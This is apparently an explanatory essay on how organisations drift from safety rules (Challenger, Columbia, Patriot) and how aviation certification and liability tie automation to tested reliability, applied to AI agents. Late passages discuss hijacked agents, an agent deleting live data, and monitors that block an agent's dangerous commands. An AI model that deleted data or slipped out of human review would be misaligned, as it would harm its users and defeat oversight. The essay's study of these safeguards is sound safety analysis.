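The January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, which sets the Pentagon's rules on autonomy in weapons, requires realistic testing and designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve every shot. It also exempts some supervised systems that defend against sudden or very large attacks from an extra review by senior officials. In November 2026 the US and China both made statements in favour of human control of AI, but such statements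 do not specify what a person must know or do to be in control.

Hawley writes that US air defence had operated for roughly 20 years under a requirement for "positive human control" that nobody had clearly defined. In his experience, developers and commanders considered the requirement met as long as someone sat at the console. He concludes that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is, in effect, fully automatic.

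Human approval protects people only if the reviewer has enough time and information to discover that the computer is wrong. The crew that fired on the Tornado had a minute and almost no outside information. Crews facing an incoming missile have similarly little time, so most of the checking has to happen beforehand, through testing, working transponders and narrower criteria for firing.

Commanders have more control over the pace when they choose whom to attack. Reviewing 37,000 names at 20 seconds each would take about 206 hours. If each review took an hour, 100 analysts working eight-hour days would need about 46 days. Waiting is a military risk because militants can move or attack in the meantime. But if the allegations about Lavender are true, the reviews were short largely because of a decision to pursue tens of thousands of junior militants quickly, and civilians bore much of the risk.

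An army could test its reviewers by planting false targets that could never lead to a strike. The rate at which reviewers reject the software's actual recommendations is harder to interpret, because a low rate could mean either that the software is accurate or that the reviewers are careless. Exercises can include similar tests for air-defence crews. Hawley reported in 2017 that the Army had begun teaching trainees to question Patriot's classifications, but incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in operational tests, particularly when events departed from the script.

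## Studies of organisations in which departures from safety rules became normal

The US Army's growing trust in Patriot's automatic mode, which its own guidance had ruled out, resembles a change at NASA that the sociologist Diane Vaughan described in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She called this gradual acceptance of departures from a safety rule the normalization of deviance. She studied the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board.

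### How seal damage became acceptable

Two rubber O-rings, the second a backup, sealed each joint between the steel sections of the shuttle's two booster rockets. Neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, expected hot gas to touch the rings. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced how both organisations responded when it did.

| Date | What engineers found | What NASA and Thiokol did |
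|---|---|---|
| 1977 | In a test, pressure opened the joint instead of closing it | Kept the design over the objections of some NASA engineers |
| November 1981 | Gas had eroded a primary ring by 0.053 inches | Left it out of the next top-level flight review |
| 1982 | Tests showed that the backup ring might not seal | Reclassified the joint, then waived the rule that required a backup |
| February 1984 | Gas had eroded rings in two joints | Calculated a maximum possible erosion of 0.090 inches and kept flying |
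| January 1985 | After a cold launch, gas had passed a primary ring | Judged the condition "not desirable but is acceptable" |
| April 1985 | A primary ring had lost 0.171 inches and never sealed | Imposed a formal launch constraint, then waived it for every later flight |

The standard for acceptable damage loosened as the damage increased. At first, any erosion contradicted the design. By 1984, erosion of up to 0.090 inches was acceptable because a ring with 0.095 inches of simulated damage had sealed in a laboratory test. The ring from the April 1985 flight lost nearly twice that supposed maximum. NASA's booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, explained that the leak check before that flight had used too little pressure to reveal a faulty seal, and that later checks used more. But higher pressure also blew holes in the putty that protected the rings. As engineers raised the pressure, the share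 of flights with damage in the nozzle joints rose from 12% to 56% and then to 88%.

In *System Effects*, Vaughan explains why continuing to fly made sense to the people involved. After a flight with damage, the next often had little or none, so the latest fix seemed to have worked. The cold in January 1985 seemed too unusual to recur. Eventually damage became so common that engineers took it as a sign that the joint was behaving as predicted. Each review also started from the level of damage that earlier reviews had accepted. NASA needed to keep to its schedule to secure funding. Senior officials also depended on the project teams for information, a problem Vaughan calls structural secrecy because the organisation's structure hid the danger without anyone having to conceal it.

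On the night before *Challenger*'s launch, Thiokol's engineers advised against flying in the cold. Managers looked at the temperatures of past flights that had ring damage and saw no pattern, but they left out the flights without damage. With those included, all four flights at 63°F or below had damage, compared with 3 of 20 at 66°F or above. *Challenger*'s joints were at 31°F when it launched. If temperature made no difference, there would be about a 0.3% chance that the four coldest past flights would all be among the seven with damage.

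### What 24 successful flights could show

The shuttle had flown 24 times without a disaster. By the rule of three, that record was compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure chance as high as about 12% per flight.

Richard Feynman, a physicist and member of the commission, reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that NASA's managers put the risk of disaster on a shuttle flight at 1 in 100,000, while working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. A true risk of 1 in 100 would produce 24 straight successes 79% of the time, so the shuttle's record was almost no evidence for the managers' figure. Supporting that figure from flights alone would have taken about 300,000 flights. Earlier solid-fuel rockets provided better evidence, with 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was reasonable for mature designs, and each shuttle had two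 boosters. The shuttle eventually flew 135 times, with two disasters, or about 1 in 68.

Officials also disregarded the evidence from the damaged rings when they counted each flight as a success. They claimed a safety factor of three because erosion on one flight had reached only a third of the ring's radius. Feynman compared this with a new bridge in which a beam cracks a third of the way through under its expected load, which means the design has failed even though the bridge is still standing.

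Feynman found the same loosening in the rules for the main engines. The original rule allowed an engine to run for half as long as two test engines had run without failure. For some turbine blades, NASA later set the limit at 1,375 seconds, even though inspectors had already found cracks at that running time. It then defended the change by counting only a completely broken blade as a failure. Feynman accepted that the blades might be safe but did not think anyone had shown that they were.

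### Columbia

In February 2003 the shuttle *Columbia* broke up on its return to Earth, killing its crew of seven. A piece of foam from the fuel tank had hit its wing during launch. The design did not allow for foam strikes, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) found that NASA had come to treat them as a maintenance problem, because the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles always needed repairs. NASA labelled the strikes "in-family", meaning within its experience. It had introduced this label after *Challenger* to direct attention to unfamiliar problems, so foam strikes received less attention because they were familiar.

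In October 2002 a large piece of foam damaged part of a booster. Managers gave this strike a lower classification than earlier ones and postponed the deadline for a fix until after *Columbia*'s flight. NASA had never tested what such a piece would do to the front edge of a wing.

NASA did stop flying shuttles, sometimes for months, when a problem was clearly linked to the risk of losing one. The Board also found one difference from *Challenger*: engineers had not written a series of increasingly worried memos about foam.

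The Board's report does not independently confirm Vaughan's theory, because she worked on its staff and, according to the NASA history volume *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, largely wrote the chapter comparing the two accidents. The downgrading of the October strike is a documented fact that does not depend on her interpretation.

### Mistake or choice

Vaughan began her research on the Challenger launch expecting to find misconduct. She examined the three most controversial rule violations described by the Presidential Commission. Vaughan (2004) writes in *Theorizing disaster* that the officials had followed NASA's rules in each case. She concluded that the launch was a "mistake, not misconduct". If she is right, an audit of whether staff followed procedure would have found little wrong, because the procedures allowed the waivers.

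In *Review of The Challenger Launch Decision*, Meiksins (1997) found Vaughan's account mostly persuasive but objected that following rules does not prove good faith. He also thought she had limited access to events at Thiokol, where engineers may have been more worried than the formal record suggests. Some of the Rogers Commission's evidence supports him. In July 1985 the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warned in a memo that a failed joint could kill people. His colleague Robert Ebeling told other engineers that Thiokol should stop shipping the motors, but later admitted that he had not told "the right people".

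Allinson (1998) argues in *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto* that the word "mistake" hides a series of choices. NASA chose Thiokol largely because its bid was the cheapest, although evaluators had ranked it last of four on design. NASA also cut safety staff, and nobody told the astronauts about the engineers' warnings. These are strong grounds for holding people responsible, but they do not refute Vaughan's account of how the safety standard shifted. After *Challenger*, the managers involved were transferred or retired early, yet the pattern returned under different people. This supports Vaughan's view that replacing individuals is not enough.

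### Signs of the process in AI deployment

The shuttle cases suggest five marks that an observer could look for before a disaster. The last column describes an imaginary software company.

| Mark | Before *Challenger* | With an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| A written rule | Hot gas must not reach the rings | A programmer must approve every change to live data |
| A departure with a benefit | Flying before fixing the joint protects the schedule | Automatic approval saves hours a day |
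| No immediate harm | 24 shuttles return safely | Months pass without a serious error |
| A new informal standard | Some erosion is acceptable | New staff learn that nobody reads the requests |
| Objections fade or go nowhere | Engineers' warnings don't reach senior officials | Anyone who wants the review back must prove that the agent is unsafe |

A practice is deviant only if it breaks a rule. Experienced users of Claude Code turn on automatic approval more often than new ones, but they break no rule unless their employer has one. The Patriot missile case is a better match, because the Army had a written rule and gained from departing from it.

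The security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to AI in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, a 2025 post on his blog, Embrace The Red. He argues that companies let unreliable language models take consequential actions, see that this usually goes well, and then drop human oversight because "it worked last time". Temporary shortcuts become the normal way of working, and people forget why the safeguards existed. He is mainly concerned about attackers who hijack agents, but he says the same drift also causes accidents, such as wiped databases. The programmer Simon Willison helped spread the argument and quoted its central passage (Willison, 2025).

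Rehberger defines the term more loosely than Vaughan, as gradual over-reliance on a model's output. He points out that companies sell agents while warning customers that the agents may compromise their systems. These warnings show that the companies know about a risk and accept it. Showing that they have drifted would require evidence that they abandoned a stricter standard.

Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, make a more detailed case about the companies that build leading models. They find four conditions in AI development that also preceded earlier disasters: pressure to release products, false assurance from past success, structural secrecy and weak independent oversight. They acknowledge important differences. AI companies employ large safety teams and discuss these dangers more openly than NASA did. Most importantly, they concede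 that the evidence is equally consistent with organisations learning under difficult conditions.

Some companies have tightened safeguards after failures of AI agents. Railway added a delay to deletions within days of the PocketOS accident, and Anthropic suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. Both were responding to visible failures, whereas normalization develops through departures that seem harmless. Researchers could detect it by surveying firms about what their written rule on review says, how often staff skip the review, whether that share has grown, and what happens to people who object. The share of skipped reviews would not be enough on its own, since some reviews are not worth doing.

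### Telling sound learning from drift

An organisation can be right to relax a rule after good results. In the Swedish mammography trial, one radiologist instead of two read low-risk images, which saved work with no sign that detection had declined. A hospital that still required two readers for such images would waste the time of scarce specialists.

An organisation is learning, and not drifting, if its decision to relax a rule meets three conditions:

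- Somebody gathered evidence on purpose to find out whether the rule was still needed.
- The evidence covers the rare, costly case that the rule exists to prevent.
- A bad result would bring the rule back.

The Swedish trial meets the first two, because researchers designed it to compare the two methods and counted the cancers each missed. They also checked safety partway through, when they could still have stopped the trial.

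NASA partly met the first condition by testing damaged rings in a laboratory. But that test covered a ring that sealed properly at the start, not one that never sealed, and none of the 24 flights had launched with joints colder than 53°F. The ring that lost 0.171 inches triggered a launch constraint, which Mulloy then waived for flight after flight. An organisation can therefore appear to learn from its tests and still fail the other two conditions.

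Suppose a company requires a programmer to approve each command that an agent runs on a live database, and drops the rule after 1,000 commands without damage. If the programmer rejected six bad commands, the clean record depended on both of them and is weak evidence of how the agent would perform alone. If only five of the commands deleted anything, the record is compatible with a failure rate of up to 45% on deletions. The company would learn more by having the agent run 300 deletion tasks, some of them confusing, on a copy of the database. If the agent failed none of them, the company could be 95% confident that the agent fails on fewer than 1% of such tasks. The company could also drop approval for commands that only read data and keep it for deletions.

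The three conditions matter less when errors do little harm and are easy to notice, as when the work is done on a disposable copy of the code. Requiring a formal trial in such cases would be wasteful.

Barkett and colleagues propose a test for AI developers that uses their published safety policies. A company that is learning should revise its policies after new safety information, while one that is normalizing deviance should loosen them after competitive events, such as a rival's launch. Researchers could run this test on existing documents, but the results might be hard to interpret. A rival's launch can also provide safety information, for example when a similar model works for months without serious harm. A written policy can also stay strict while staff stop following it, the kind of drift Rehberger describes.

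### What case studies after a disaster can establish

Vaughan had access to more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents and the transcripts of 160 official interviews. With records like these, a researcher can show how a standard changed, who knew about it, and that competent people who followed the rules could still approve a dangerous launch. Studies of working AI companies rarely have comparable records, because companies seldom release internal documents unless an investigator forces them to.

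Studies of disasters, like public inquiries, cannot show how often relaxing a safety rule leads to disaster. If 1,000 organisations relax a rule and ten of them suffer a disaster, investigators will find a relaxed rule in all ten cases, even though 99% of the organisations came to no harm. Barkett and colleagues cite a review of 33 studies that found normalization of deviance in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, health care and rail. That suggests the process is common, but if it rarely causes accidents, it is a poor warning sign.

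Hindsight is another problem. Feynman compared flying with damaged O-rings to Russian roulette, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board replied that nobody at NASA had seen it that way at the time. But the comparison of cold and warm flights does not depend on hindsight, because managers had all the data for it the night before the Challenger launch.

Finding out which practices prevent drift requires studying organisations that avoided it. Vaughan later studied air traffic control, which *System Effects, Failure, and Repair* (Vaughan, 2023) treats as a contrasting case because it mostly gets things right. Comparing one success with two shuttle disasters can suggest which practices matter, but researchers would need many more organisations to separate the effects of those practices from the other differences between a control tower and a launch site.

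## Aviation certification as a record of delegation tied to tested reliability

Air traffic control, Vaughan's contrasting case, is part of an industry that has handed decisions to machines for decades. It has done so under the explicit principle that the worse a failure would be, the rarer it must be. Before an airline may let an autopilot land in fog, even one that has worked so far, the manufacturer must satisfy a regulator, which in the United States is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

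### How severity sets the permitted failure rate

The current US rule, the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), applies common criteria to the systems of large airliners, including flight controls and engines. An advisory circular from the same week, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), describes an accepted way to comply:

1. Early in the design, engineers carry out a functional hazard assessment. They list what each system does and ask what would happen if it stopped working or did the wrong thing. They update the list as the design changes.
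2. They rate each failure by its effect on the aircraft, its crew and its passengers.
3. The rating determines how often the failure may occur.
4. The manufacturer shows by analysis and tests that the design meets this limit.

| Severity | Typical effect | Permitted chance per flight hour | Software level | Software objectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion | A | 71 |
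| Hazardous | A few deaths or serious injuries, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | 1 in 10 million | B | 69 |
| Major | Distress, possible injuries, much harder work for the crew | 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 |
| Minor | Slightly more work or some discomfort | 1 in 1,000 | D | 26 |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | E | 0 |

If each category is a hundred times as bad as the one below it, these limits keep the expected loss per hour the same for all of them.

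Engineers must assume that any single component can fail on any flight, however unlikely the failure, and no such failure may be catastrophic. If the analysis relies on the crew to rescue the aircraft, the manufacturer must verify that the pilots will receive a warning, recognise it and have time to act. The FAA does not consider it feasible to calculate the probability of a crew error, so a manufacturer cannot simply claim that pilots will catch 99 failures in 100.

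*New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) explains that the limit of one in a billion comes from a rough calculation. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, accumulates about 10 million hours. If each aircraft has 100 possible catastrophic failures, each must occur less than once in a billion hours to keep the expected number across the fleet to no more than one. Rushby notes that manufacturers now build some types in the thousands. In a fleet of 5,000, the expected number would be about 50 if each possible failure only just met the limit, so even this strict standard doesn't cap total damage as use grows.

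### Software levels

Software doesn't wear out, so engineers cannot estimate its failure rate as they would for a pump. Manufacturers usually follow DO-178C, an industry standard completed in 2011, which sets objectives for how they develop and check the code. Developers must, for example, trace requirements to the code and its tests. At higher levels, people outside the development team must carry out more of the checks. The table's last column gives the number of objectives at each level, as listed in Rushby's *Explaining Software Certification*.

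These objectives show that the code does what its requirements specify, but none of them measures how often the software fails. Holloway and Graydon (2018), in *Explicate ’78*, reconstructed the standard's unstated argument for NASA and the FAA and found that it relies on a separate safety process and on correct system requirements. If engineers rate a hazard too low, they will build the wrong system, and to too low an assurance level, even if they follow the standard.

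### Automatic landing

In the early 1960s British regulators decided that automatic landing should cause at most one fatal accident in ten million landings, about ten times better than human pilots' record. By the rule of three, showing this by counting accidents would have taken 30 million landings without a fatal one. Engineers instead measured how far each touchdown fell from the intended point and used the spread to estimate how often an aircraft would miss the runway. Because every safe landing provided a measurement, they could make this estimate without waiting for accidents.

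In June 1965 a Trident airliner made the first automatic touchdown on a passenger flight. Crews could use the system in clear weather, when they could see the runway and take over. Regulators then approved the Trident for progressively worse visibility.

| Approval | International category | Lowest visibility in that category |
|---|---|---|
| Before automatic landing | I | 800 metres |
| February 1968 | II | 400 metres |
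| May 1972 | IIIA | 200 metres |
| 1975 | IIIB | 50 metres |

An individual airline's limit could be stricter than the category's. Under FAA guidance, an airline new to the lowest-visibility landings should also complete at least 100 successful ones in normal service with each aircraft type, and more if too many are unsuccessful.

In the clear-weather landings, the autopilot did the same job as in fog, but the pilot could still correct it. Engineers could therefore gather evidence at low risk before delegating landings in fog, where the stakes were higher. Because pilots cannot check the autopilot in fog, the Trident also needed three autopilot channels, so that two could outvote a faulty third.

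### Twin-engine flights over oceans

A twin-engine aircraft that loses one engine must reach an airport before the other fails. US rules therefore kept twin-engine airliners within 60 minutes' flying time of a suitable airport. The ETOPS (extended operations) programme relaxed this limit. The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007) recounts its history, and the Code of Federal Regulations' *Extended Operations (ETOPS)* gives the engine shutdown rates now required.

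| Permitted diversion time | Introduced | Maximum shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours | Illustrative chance of losing both engines, per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 minutes | 1977, in the Caribbean | – | – |
| 120 minutes | 1985 | 0.05 | 1 in 100 million |
| 180 minutes | 1988 | 0.02 | 1 in 420 million |
| Over 180 minutes | 2000 for limited use, 2007 generally | 0.01 | 1 in 1.25 billion |

The last column assumes that the engines fail independently and that the nearest airport is always as far away as the rules allow, taking 240 minutes for the last row. If each engine fails at a rate λ per hour and the diversion takes T hours, the chance of losing both engines is 2λ × λT per flight hour. Going from 120 to 180 minutes lengthens the exposure by half, but the regulator also set a stricter shutdown limit, so the risk falls by about three quarters.

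The FAA normally wants at least 250,000 engine-hours before it approves an aircraft and engine on the basis of service experience. An engine shutting down at the maximum rate allowed for 180-minute approval would have only about five shutdowns in that time. That count alone is weak evidence, because it is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.006 to 0.047 per 1,000 hours. The FAA also examines the cause of each shutdown and requires a fix where one is possible. After approval, it monitors the worldwide fleet and can withdraw approval if shutdowns become too common.

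Both engines can also fail from a shared cause. In 2001 an Air Transat Airbus on an ETOPS flight lost power in both engines over the Atlantic because a fuel leak had emptied its tanks, and the crew glided to the Azores. The 2007 rule added a low-fuel alert and limits on doing the same maintenance on both engines at once.

In setting ETOPS rules, the FAA responded to industry demand as well as accumulated evidence. It acknowledges growing pressure from airlines, and it created a 207-minute allowance in the North Pacific at the industry's request. For the Boeing 777, which entered service in 1995, it introduced a way to approve long flights through targeted tests, without any service record. Federal regulations still allow this if the manufacturer deals with faults known from its earlier aircraft, dismantles and inspects a tested engine, and flies maximum-length diversions on one engine.

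ETOPS flights increased from under 1,000 a month in 1985 to over 1,000 a day in 2004, while the shutdown rate fell by more than half. If the risk per flight fell by three quarters, as in the table, a thirtyfold increase in flights would still raise the expected number of double failures about sevenfold.

### Why testing alone cannot show one in a billion

An engine fails often enough for engineers to measure its failure rate, but critical software should almost never fail. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated how long it would take to test software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. One copy would run for about 1.14 million years, on average, before it failed. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take about 114 years.

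They then considered two shortcuts. One is to fix each fault as engineers find it and extrapolate the improvement. In one experiment, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to 0.08% as programmers removed faults. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

The other shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of the software, which then vote, as the Trident's autopilots did. If each version fails once in a million inputs and the failures are independent, two of the three will fail together about three times in a trillion. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases. When researchers ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Showing that joint failures are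 rare enough takes as long as testing the whole system. A company that uses one AI model to check another has the same problem.

Butler and Finelli found one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely but can be tested quickly. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing to the same standard takes about 16 months. Some AI systems fit this description. One that approves a single large payment a day could be tested on thousands of simulated payments in an hour, but somebody must know the right answer for each, and the simulated payments must resemble real ones.

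### What the regime relies on instead

Rushby proposes that DO-178C works by making it more likely that software contains no dangerous fault at all. If a is the chance that it contains one, and b is the chance per hour that such a fault causes a disaster, the chance of surviving n hours is

(1 − a) + a × (1 − b)ⁿ.

If a is 1%, the chance of never having a disaster is at least 99%, however long the fleet flies. The other 1% still matters, but a new type flies few hours at first because it starts with only a few aircraft. Ten of them might fly about 10,000 hours in six months. If flight tests suggest that b is at most 1 in 100,000, the chance of surviving that period is 99.9%. Each safe period then supports a lower estimate of b, which justifies a larger fleet. Rushby has heard certifiers say they would wait a while before flying in a new type.

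Nobody has measured a, so the model can show how certification could work but can't prove that it does. Service records provide only limited evidence. The Airbus A320 family had flown about 100 million hours without a catastrophic software failure, but that record alone would give only about an even chance of flying another 100 million hours without one.

Rushby attributes the good record partly to conditions outside the standard. Investigators look into every accident, aircraft designs change in steps 10 to 20 years apart, and a few experienced companies do most of the work. Rushby also reported in 2011 that almost all known flight-software failures came from flawed requirements, not programming errors. In 2005 an Airbus A340 on its way to London lost power in two engines because the software gave control to a faulty fuel computer that could not send commands, and kept the backup computers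 switched off. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) to push the nose back down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. According to the US House transportation committee's final report in 2020, MCAS was first designed for rare high-speed manoeuvres. It activated only when readings of both the wing's angle to the airflow and the forces on the aircraft were abnormal, and it could move the stabiliser by 0.6 degrees.

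In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, dropped the force reading, and raised the limit about fourfold, to 2.5 degrees. MCAS could also activate again after a pilot had countered it. It now depended on one angle sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two.

Boeing had rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", and kept that rating. The FAA's scale permits one "major" failure in 100,000 hours, and the ban on single catastrophic failures doesn't apply. Boeing based the rating on the assumption that pilots would quickly recognise and correct the problem. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had moved the stabiliser without producing the other warnings a faulty sensor would set off. The House committee reported that in a 2012 test a Boeing pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond and judged the result catastrophic.

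The FAA was poorly placed to correct the rating. The US transport department's inspector general reported in 2020 that Boeing had not sent certification documents to the FAA describing the 2016 change. Some FAA test pilots knew of it, but important certification engineers did not.

On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor on a Lion Air flight repeatedly triggered MCAS, and the plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA reminded pilots of the procedure for a runaway stabiliser while Boeing worked on new software. An internal FAA analysis that December estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but the aircraft stayed in service. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after another false reading, killing 157 people, for a total of 346 deaths in the two crashes. Regulators then grounded the type worldwide. When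 the FAA cleared it to fly again in November 2020, MCAS compared both sensors and could activate only once per event.

This is the best-documented case of stakes growing while the required reliability stayed the same. The failure was in the hazard rating, because software built to a low hazard level can meet every objective for that level and still crash an aircraft. A similar accident had already happened in 2009, when a false altitude reading led the automatic throttle of an older 737 to cut power near Amsterdam. The crew did not notice the falling speed in time, and nine people died.

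Congress responded with a 2020 law. As the law required, the FAA's 2024 circular puts more emphasis on documenting failures and pilots' response times. The proposed rule *Disclosure of Safety Critical Information* (Federal Register, 2024) would require manufacturers to keep disclosing such information as a design changes.

### How much carries over to AI agents

Automatic landing is one narrow function, so engineers could list the ways it might fail. Nobody can do that for a general-purpose agent, but a company can do it for the actions it lets the agent take. A hazard assessment of PocketOS's systems would have considered the deletion of the storage volume. Because one command removed the live data and apparently the backups too, the design would have broken the rule that no single failure may be catastrophic, whichever model sent the command.

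Frequent updates are a harder problem. Engine-hours remain good evidence because the engine changes slowly and the FAA reviews the changes, while an AI company may replace its model every few months. Evidence from before a change can still be useful, as *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) shows with an example of autonomous vehicles that move to a new setting. After 200 scenarios there without a failure, confidence in their reliability was 84.4%. A record of 1,000 failure-free scenarios in the old setting raised this to 89.9%, but a longer record would have added little. The calculation assumed 90% confidence that the new setting was no more dangerous than the old. To reuse old evidence in this way, an AI company would need similar grounds to believe that an update had made nothing important worse.

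AI agents already get plenty of use. If 100,000 people each use a coding agent for 20 hours a week, they produce 250,000 hours of use in less than a day. But while manufacturers have to report engine shutdowns to a regulator, no comparable body collects agents' errors. Better reporting would therefore do more than longer trials to make an ETOPS-style programme possible.

DO-178C itself transfers poorly to neural networks, because they have no specific lines of code that implement a given requirement. Rushby's proposal to add a simple monitor to a complex system is more promising, because engineers can check a short program that blocks dangerous commands much more thoroughly than the model that issues them. If the model issues a dangerous command once in 1,000 actions and the monitor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a fault that lets such commands through, the combined risk is at most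 about one in a million per action. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a similar design for vehicles, in which a separate checker can hand control to a fallback. A monitor only helps with dangers that somebody has specified, so it would stop a deletion more easily than a plausible but wrong diagnosis.

### Machine learning in aircraft

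Regulators are extending certification to machine learning in stages. In 2024 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance that adds "learning assurance" to the usual methods, which means developers must show that their training data cover the conditions of use and that the trained model performs well on new data. In November 2025 EASA issued its first formal proposal for rules on trustworthy AI, open for comment until February 2026. The proposal covers AI that assists people or works alongside them, and leaves more independent systems for later.

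The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety separates systems that stop learning before they enter service from those that continue to learn in use. It favours starting with lower-risk applications and using that experience to judge the next ones. American and European standards bodies have been writing a joint standard for machine learning. At the start of 2026, neither the FAA nor its European counterpart had adopted general requirements for certifying machine learning in aircraft.

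This caution can delay technology that would save lives. Rushby credits software that warns pilots of approaching terrain with the most significant recent improvement in aircraft safety. Half of all aviation deaths had come from accidents in which disoriented crews flew sound aircraft into the ground, and the software largely ended them. If a machine-learning system could prevent as many crashes, people would die in preventable crashes during each year spent certifying it.

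## Liability, insurance and staged rollout as brakes on delegation

Most AI systems don't need a regulator's approval before use, but their owners may still delegate fewer decisions to them if they expect to pay for the systems' mistakes. Liability law can make owners pay, and insurers can charge them more for taking bigger risks. In a few industries, such as driverless taxis, regulators also require a staged rollout.

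### Making the deployer pay

People who bear only part of a loss tend to check too little, as in Lijo's model. Liability is meant to make whoever decides bear the rest. A company that expects to pay for all the harm its system does will test and check as much as is worthwhile for society as a whole, without a regulator telling it what to delegate.

Liability fails as a brake when the company can't pay for the harm it causes. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses people and firms whose assets are smaller than the harm they might cause. Suppose a start-up with $10 million in assets sells an agent that makes payments for its customers. Each year there is a 1% chance of a fault that costs the customers $100 million, and $200,000 worth of testing would halve that chance. The testing is worth doing because it would prevent an average loss of $500,000 a year. But the start-up can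 lose only its $10 million, so the testing saves it just $50,000 a year on average, and it skips the tests. A large company can create the same problem by putting risky work into a subsidiary with few assets.

Liability also weakens when victims cannot prove what caused their loss. Subpostmasters could not show that Horizon was at fault because the Post Office and Fujitsu held the records. If only one victim in five can prove the cause, a company pays for about a fifth of the damage and has too little reason to prevent the rest.

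### Blame on the nearest person

The law may also hold the wrong person responsible. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) studied how blame for accidents in automated systems can fall on a human operator who had little control. EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers in industry, describes a moral crumple zone as protecting the technology "at the expense of the nearest human operator", whereas a car's crumple zone protects the driver.

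In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car with a safety driver killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the software never identified her as a pedestrian and that the safety driver had been looking at a phone. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable and charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The driver was partly at fault, but experiments on supervision suggest that many people in that job would eventually stop watching. Uber settled with the victim's family, so it bore some of the cost.

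Courts can divide liability between the manufacturer of an automated system and its user. In August 2025 a Florida jury found Tesla 33% responsible and the driver 67% responsible for a fatal 2019 crash involving Tesla's Autopilot system. It ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, mostly in punitive damages.

A company that uses AI agents may keep a human approver mainly to have someone to blame. An approver who sees hundreds of requests a day may catch few errors, but if signing off makes the employee responsible instead of the company, the company has less reason to make the agent reliable or to give the approver enough time to review requests.

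### Less liability and fewer accidents

A change in US aviation law provides some evidence of how people respond when liability shifts. A 1994 act exempted manufacturers of small aircraft from product liability claims once a plane was 18 years old. Using this cut-off, Helland and Tabarrok (2012) estimated in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* that the probability of an accident fell by about 13.6% when the manufacturer's liability ended.

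The likely reason is that owners and pilots took more care because they could no longer expect compensation from the manufacturer. They flew somewhat less, made fewer night flights and filed flight plans more often. The improvement can't have come from better design because the manufacturers had built these planes decades earlier, as Tabarrok points out in Marginal Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013). Part of the gain came from people giving up flights they would have liked to make.

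The study supports the principle behind liability, that people take more care when they bear the loss and control the risk, although some read it as a case against liability. A pilot may die in a crash, whereas a benefits office that relies on a faulty AI system loses little. Exempting the system's developer from liability would therefore make the office more careful only if the office became liable instead. The study can't show whether liability makes manufacturers design safer products.

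Heavy liability can keep people using older, more dangerous equipment. Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, report that aircraft makers' liability expenses rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986. They conclude that this cut sales of new small aircraft by 90%, and that the ageing of the fleet raised the accident rate by 25% to 35% between 1981 and 2000. The size of the effect is doubtful, because recession and fuel prices also hurt sales in the early 1980s. But the mechanism is plausible, and a hospital would suffer in the same way if it could not get a good diagnostic tool because the manufacturer feared lawsuits.

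### Product liability in the European Union

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026 and explicitly counts software as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. Several provisions deal with the problem of proof:

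- A court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence if the claim is plausible, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court must presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely. The manufacturer can rebut the presumption.
- The manufacturer stays liable for defects caused by software updates under its control, which matters for AI products that change every few months.

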